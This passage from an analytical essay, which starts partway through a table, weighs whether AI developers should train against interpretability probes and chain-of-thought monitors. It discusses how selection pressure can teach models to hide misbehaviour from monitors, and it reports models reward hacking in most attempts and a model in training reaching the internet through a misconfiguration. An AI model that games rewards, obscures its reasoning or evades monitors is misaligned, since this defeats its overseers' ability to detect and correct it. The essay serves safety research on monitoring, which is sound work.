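| Misaligned models that revision really fixes | Aligned models among the 100 that now pass |
|---|---|
| None | 10 |
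| A quarter | 30 |
| Half | 50 or 51 |
| Three quarters | 71 |

Revising models that fail the test works as well as training new ones if revision really fixes about half of the misaligned models that failed, and it takes far fewer full training runs. The developer can't use the same test to measure the share that were really fixed, because every revised model passes it. New evaluations based on the observed failures have the same weakness if the developer keeps adjusting the model until it passes them too. To estimate the share, the developer needs a test that nobody used during the revision.

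A commenter on *The Future of Aligning Deep Learning systems*, an essay by a writer called williawa, derived a similar condition. Let p_c be the share of models that are misaligned and get caught, and p_u the share that are misaligned and don't. A developer who discards the caught ones ends up with a misaligned model with probability

p_u / (1 − p_c)

Training on interpretability is then better only if it produces misaligned models less often than this. With 81% caught and 9% missed, the threshold is 47%. Williawa objected that a real model has many tendencies and misbehaves only on some occasions, rather than being wholly aligned or misaligned. If so, a test selects among tendencies, and those it misses can persist in later models.

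### Faults that pass from one model to the next

Suppose each new generation of models acquires ten bad tendencies during training. The monitor exposes nine, the developer removes them, and one remains. If a share h of the undetected tendencies carries over to the next generation, their number gradually approaches

1 / (1 − h)

The number of undetected tendencies is 2 if half of them carry over from one generation to the next and 10 if 90% do. The monitor detects nine tendencies in every generation, so its results don't show that others are accumulating. This accumulation happens even if training doesn't favour undetected tendencies over detected ones.

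Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* warns that selecting against observed reward hacking might only obscure it, by pushing the model towards misbehaviour that is more likely to go undetected. Each generation of models would then acquire tendencies that are harder to detect than the last generation's.

Faults can carry over when developers train new models on text that older ones wrote. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* notes that OpenAI sometimes does this, and expresses moderate concern that it will make faults hard to fix in later models. The argument depends heavily on what share of the faults carries over, which Redwood doesn't estimate. A developer could measure this by giving one model a harmless quirk, training the next model on its outputs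 in the usual way, and checking whether the quirk survives.

### Repairing the training task

A developer can also watch a detector's score during a run without putting it in the reward. One commenter on williawa's essay describes how this could work for reward hacking:

1. When the average score starts to rise, the developer halts the run and finds the batches of training in which it rose.
2. Among the tasks in those batches, the developer looks for ones that the model could not solve before and suddenly can. The model's answers show how it cheated.
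3. The developer fixes these tasks and any others with the same flaw, builds a classifier for that way of cheating, and checks what else the model can suddenly solve.
4. Training resumes from a copy of the model saved before the score rose.

Fixing a flaw in a task removes the reward for all cheating that exploits the flaw, whether or not the detector flags it, while a penalty lowers the reward only for flagged cheating. Returning to the saved copy also matters, because the later model has learned to cheat and might do so on other tasks.

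Training doesn't reward the model for hiding its cheating, but the flaws that the detector never exposed still reward cheating itself. The commenter is therefore only partly right that, without an incentive to hide, a model could learn to cheat undetectably only by chance. Suppose 100 tasks are flawed and the detector reacts to cheating on 90 of them. After those 90 are repaired, cheating is rewarded on only ten tasks, but the detector misses it on all ten. The average score will suggest no cheating, as it did after OpenAI patched the cheats that its monitor caught. The search for similar flaws may find some of the remaining ten.

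Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) proposes using probes in this way, to pause runs and to find broken or impossible tasks before training continues. The probes detect reward hacking using an activation direction computed from simple, artificial coding examples. Goodfire reports that they caught cases that monitors reading the chain of thought had missed. It also reports reward hacking in 50 to 96% of attempts by three open models on three benchmarks, including reasoning about hidden tests and reproducing memorised solutions. If cheating is that common, an alert on one attempt is weak evidence that the task is broken, so the developer would have to compare alert rates between tasks. Goodfire, which sells interpretability tools, says it is still researching how much repairing such tasks reduces reward hacking.

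OpenAI already monitors its training runs with activation probes, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. The probes first screen for suspicious patterns, other models then examine the reasoning and actions, and people respond to serious alerts. In September 2026, a model in training reached the live internet through a misconfigured network service. The system flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, while the run was still under way. The article describes the performance of the whole system, so it's unclear how much the probes contributed. Fixing a misconfiguration like this removes an opportunity to misbehave, and it doesn't reward the model for a lower probe score.

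After an alert, developers can also leave the flagged answers out of training. The model then learns nothing from those answers, but training still reinforces the cheating that the detector missed. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* suggests having a judge model describe the misbehaviour in general terms, turning the description into a principle, and training the model to follow it. This should, according to the essay, produce less hidden misbehaviour than a penalty would, because a principle can also cover versions that the detector misses. The essay presents this as an untested idea.

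### Internals as an untouched test

Many critics of training on a model's internals accept that it might improve behaviour, but they object because they want to keep interpretability as a held-out test. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* names Bronson Schoen as the commenter who made this case to Neel Nanda. Schoen doubts that developers would check whether a useful technique damages that test before adopting it. He points out that Anthropic originally trained on chains of thought. He also says that OpenAI uses deliberative alignment, which trains a model to reason about written safety rules, without having shown that the model's reasoning stays honest.

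In *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, Nanda argues that it is inconsistent to single out activations as something not to train on, because all training optimises some imperfect stand-in for good behaviour. Whether a particular stand-in is safe to optimise is, he argues, an empirical question. To rule out a method, he thinks critics would have to show that it makes activations harder to read, and also that either the method fails at its purpose or the tools it breaks are important. He thinks the case against training on the chain of thought was easier to make, because anyone can read the chain of thought and it is clearly useful.

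Nanda's reply that interpretability includes many tools assumes that the tools' errors are not strongly correlated. In MacDermott's example, a second test raises the chance of an aligned model from 50% to 90% only if its errors are independent of the first test's. If training against a linear probe also misleads tools that translate activations into text, having several tools offers much less protection. Nanda says he doesn't know whether it does mislead them. Researchers could find out by training against one tool and measuring the errors of the others on the same labelled cases.

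His other reply, that interpretability had not yet proved its value as a test, was weaker by autumn 2026 than it had been in February. In October, OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) listed activation probes as the first layer of its system for monitoring its own models. Adopting a probe doesn't prove that it is accurate, but a developer that relies on probes would lose part of its monitoring if training broke them.

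Nanda also thinks the damage to audits depends on the purpose of the training. He guesses that using internals to train a model to be safe would damage audits much more than using them to train it to write tidier code or adapt to a user's language.

Williawa makes a more direct case for training on internals. Suppose a policy writes 32 answers and an accurate probe flags 16 of them for cheating. Almost all of the other 16 are honest, perhaps 15 with one missed cheat, so reinforcing them mostly reinforces honesty. At this stage, reinforcement learning works much like MacDermott's fresh draws, since it selects among things the model already does. The resemblance weakens as the policy starts to produce variations on whatever earned a reward, including the missed cheat.

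By the same reasoning, williawa expects backpropagation through a probe to fail, because gradient descent can shift activations slightly much more easily than it can change complex behaviour. Williawa ranks a frozen reader above a probe on the policy's own activations, and ranks Byrnes's separation of beliefs from desires above both. Williawa concedes that the argument probably fails if a superintelligent model actively works out how to subvert the probe.

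A commenter on Nanda's post noted that a reward model with a linear output is essentially a probe on its own final activations, and that developers have trained with such models without obvious damage to interpretability. But a reward model is normally a separate network from the policy, so this precedent supports training with frozen readers more than training with probes on the policy itself.

### Refitting a probe during training

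Nanda expects refitting the probe during training to make the training more effective, but he worries that it could leave the finished model hard to probe. The model would already have trained against a long series of probes, so a new probe fitted at the end would probably make similar errors to the earlier ones.

A commenter challenged this by separating three outcomes. The model may improve without shifting its representations, shift them in a way that a refitted probe can still read, or shift them in a way that no probe of that kind can read. Refitting fails only in the third case. The commenter argued that a model whose first shift was readable would probably keep shifting in readable ways, so refitting is no riskier than using a frozen probe in the first place.

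Nanda answered that repeatedly refitting the probe puts much more pressure on whether a probe can read the activations. The two positions differ mainly on how risky each round is. A run of 5,000 steps with a new probe every 100 steps has 50 rounds. If each round carried an independent 2% chance of a shift to a form probes can't read, the chance of at least one such shift would be 64%. With a 0.1% chance per round, the total would be 5%.

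Refitting probes during training left the property readable in one study, but preserved detection less well than a frozen reader in another. A developer who refits probes should therefore keep a different kind of detector out of training, not just another linear probe.

### When training on the test is better

One reply to MacDermott is that keeping a good test out of training is not always the best choice. Bayes' rule gives the odds that a model which passes is aligned:

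odds after passing = odds before the test × P(pass if aligned) / P(pass if misaligned)

Training on the test can change both the odds that a model is aligned before the test and how likely aligned and misaligned models are to pass. In MacDermott's example, the odds before the test are 1 to 9, and an aligned model is nine times as likely to pass as a misaligned one, so the odds after passing are even. If training on the test raised the share of aligned models to 60% but also taught every misaligned model to pass, the test would no longer distinguish aligned models from misaligned ones. Yet a model that passed would have a 60% chance of being aligned instead of 50%, and it would take one training run to get such a model instead of five or six.

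How likely this is depends partly on timing. A weak model early in training may be unable to get around a test that a stronger one would beat easily, and values acquired early may last. Williawa also favours using internals near the beginning of training for this reason. But a badly chosen test can lower the share of aligned models. For example, rewarding models for admitting few mistakes favours those that hide mistakes over those that report them.

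Because every model now passes the first test, the developer also needs a second test, kept out of training, to confirm the 60%. A developer could use both tests on cheaper trial runs to find out which training methods raise the share of aligned models, and then choose a method for the main run.

*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* recommends using some detectors in training and reserving others for evaluation, with the split chosen so that the two groups make different errors. As evidence that some detectors are safe to train on, it cites *The Obfuscation Atlas*, a FAR.AI experiment in which a strong detector penalty combined with a strong KL penalty produced honest policies.

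A held-out test can also become less useful over time. A commenter on williawa's essay credits Herbie Bradley with suggesting that developers train on a test once it has almost no value left as a held-out one. That is sensible if the developer has measured the decline and has a replacement ready. Otherwise, the suggestion could become an excuse to train on the last good test.

### The rule for chains of thought

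Developers have more experience with keeping the chain of thought out of training. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) compares the chain of thought to activations, because both may contain information that training explicitly discourages in outputs, such as an intention to misbehave. A grader that reads the chain of thought during training can discourage that information there too.

In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers have structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, under the proposal's guidelines automated graders should not see the chain of thought, so that models don't learn to evade monitoring of it. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning.

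Developers have found such a rule difficult to follow. Redwood Research reports that Anthropic accidentally exposed about 8% of Claude Mythos Preview's chains of thought to the reward function, and that the same error affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. An earlier error had exposed far fewer of Opus 4.6's chains of thought, mostly near the end of training. Redwood praised OpenAI at the time for apparently avoiding this problem. OpenAI later built a system to scan its training runs for such exposure and found that it had also exposed chains of thought to some of its graders.

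OpenAI concluded that the exposure had probably done little harm. Seeing the reasoning had no easily measured effect on the graders' scores, and a measure of how well monitors could predict the model's behaviour stayed fairly constant. Redwood Research mostly agreed, and estimated that this evidence removed about 80% of the concern the incident would otherwise have caused.

The remaining concern is about rare effects. The affected grader scored 1.5% of the relevant answers for GPT-5.4 Thinking. Redwood considers a case where the model mentioned a misaligned goal in 0.1% of those and the grader marked down only the answers that did so. That would be 15 answers in a million. (Redwood's review gives ten times as many, apparently because of a multiplication error.) In a run of ten million answers, 150 would be marked down in a way that discouraged the model from mentioning such a goal, and the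 average scores would barely change. Redwood puts the chance that the training suppressed such admissions at perhaps 3%, but OpenAI's public evidence doesn't rule it out.

Other influences may matter more than these accidents. Redwood points to training on outputs, which can also change the reasoning, and to training on text from earlier models. It therefore thinks that focusing too heavily on keeping graders away from the chain of thought is a mistake. However, OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* found that reinforcement learning at the scale then used for frontier models did not appear to make them meaningfully harder to monitor.

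How much training harms monitoring also depends on what the grader rewards. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* quotes a paper by Kaufmann and colleagues, *Aligned, Orthogonal or In-conflict*, which divides the reward into a part for outputs and a part for the chain of thought. In their experiments, monitoring became harder when the two parts conflicted, for example when the model could earn more for its output by doing something it lost reward for mentioning. They predict that training won't harm monitoring if the parts are unrelated and will improve it if they agree. The same distinction could help with activations, since a probe penalty conflicts with the task's reward far more when the model can pass only by cheating than when the probe penalizes invented dates.

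Activations are easier to keep out of the reward than a chain of thought is. A chain of thought is text beside the answer, so a grader can receive it by accident. An ordinary grader never receives activations, so someone would have to connect a probe to the reward. But access rules can't stop training updates from changing the activations, or stop staff from choosing between models by their probe scores.

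No developer seems to have published an equally plain rule on whether probe scores may be used in a reward. The closest is OpenAI's October account of its monitoring system, whose first layer reads activations. One section is headed "Monitoring agents without incentivizing obfuscation or evasion", so OpenAI evidently recognises the problem, but the heading alone is not a rule.

Even a strict rule against using a monitor's readings as rewards would let developers use them to choose between models. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI's guidelines tell developers to track whether models recognise tests and to set thresholds that block progress. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that the company evaluates, both during training and before deployment, how easily it can monitor a model, and that a model must pass a safety review to reach the next stage. These precautions are reasonable,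 but if staff revise a model until its measured test awareness falls below the threshold, the measure is no longer an independent test of awareness, even though no grader received it.

### What a developer would need to record

Whether a monitor is held out depends on its history, so neither its accuracy nor the model's final score can establish it. A reviewer would need the following records:

| Record | What it allows a reviewer to check |
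|---|---|
| The detector's weights, layer, threshold and training examples, dated before the run | Whether anyone adjusted the detector after seeing results |
| Everyone and everything that received its scores, including reward functions, labellers, data filters and staff | Whether the scores influenced training directly |
| Every model version tested, with its scores and what the developer did next | Whether a pass came at the first attempt or after many revisions |
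| Tasks repaired and data removed because of an alert | Which kinds of misbehaviour the monitor can no longer test independently |
| Detectors used in training, including every refit, and how far their errors overlap with the held-out one's | Whether the test is independent or nearly a copy |
| Earlier models whose outputs entered the training data, and whether the monitor helped to select them | Whether selection in an earlier generation carried over |

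Developers also have to check that the records are accurate. Anthropic didn't intend to expose those chains of thought, so a written policy would have misdescribed its training. Redwood Research suggests inspecting 100 random examples of exactly what the reward function received. If 8% of all examples contained a chain of thought, the sample would almost certainly include at least one. If only 0.01% did, as in a smaller leak, the chance would be about 1%.

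To catch such small leaks, Redwood proposes an automated test that changes only the chain of thought in stored examples and checks whether the reward changes. A developer could test a probe the same way, by replacing its scores with random numbers and confirming that every reward, label and data filter gives the same result as before. This would reveal accidental connections in the software, but not whether a staff member had looked at the scores before choosing a model. Redwood guesses that a fairly reliable process for catching exposed chains of thought would take a couple of person-weeks to build.

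If a leak occurs, a reviewer needs to know how much it changed the rewards. Redwood Research would like to know how much a grader's rewards change on average when it sees the chain of thought, relative to the normal variation in rewards. For a leaked probe score, the equivalent is the difference between rewards computed with and without the score. A reviewer also needs to know how much reinforcement learning took place, because a tiny influence repeated over enough answers can still change a model. OpenAI did not publish how much it used, which is commercially sensitive.

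Some of these records could therefore go only to an outside reviewer under a confidentiality agreement. The reviewer would also need assurance that nobody had edited them. According to The Indian Express, OpenAI's guidelines already recommend tamper-proof storage for transcripts of its agents' actions. The same kind of storage could hold the list of who received a detector's scores and when.
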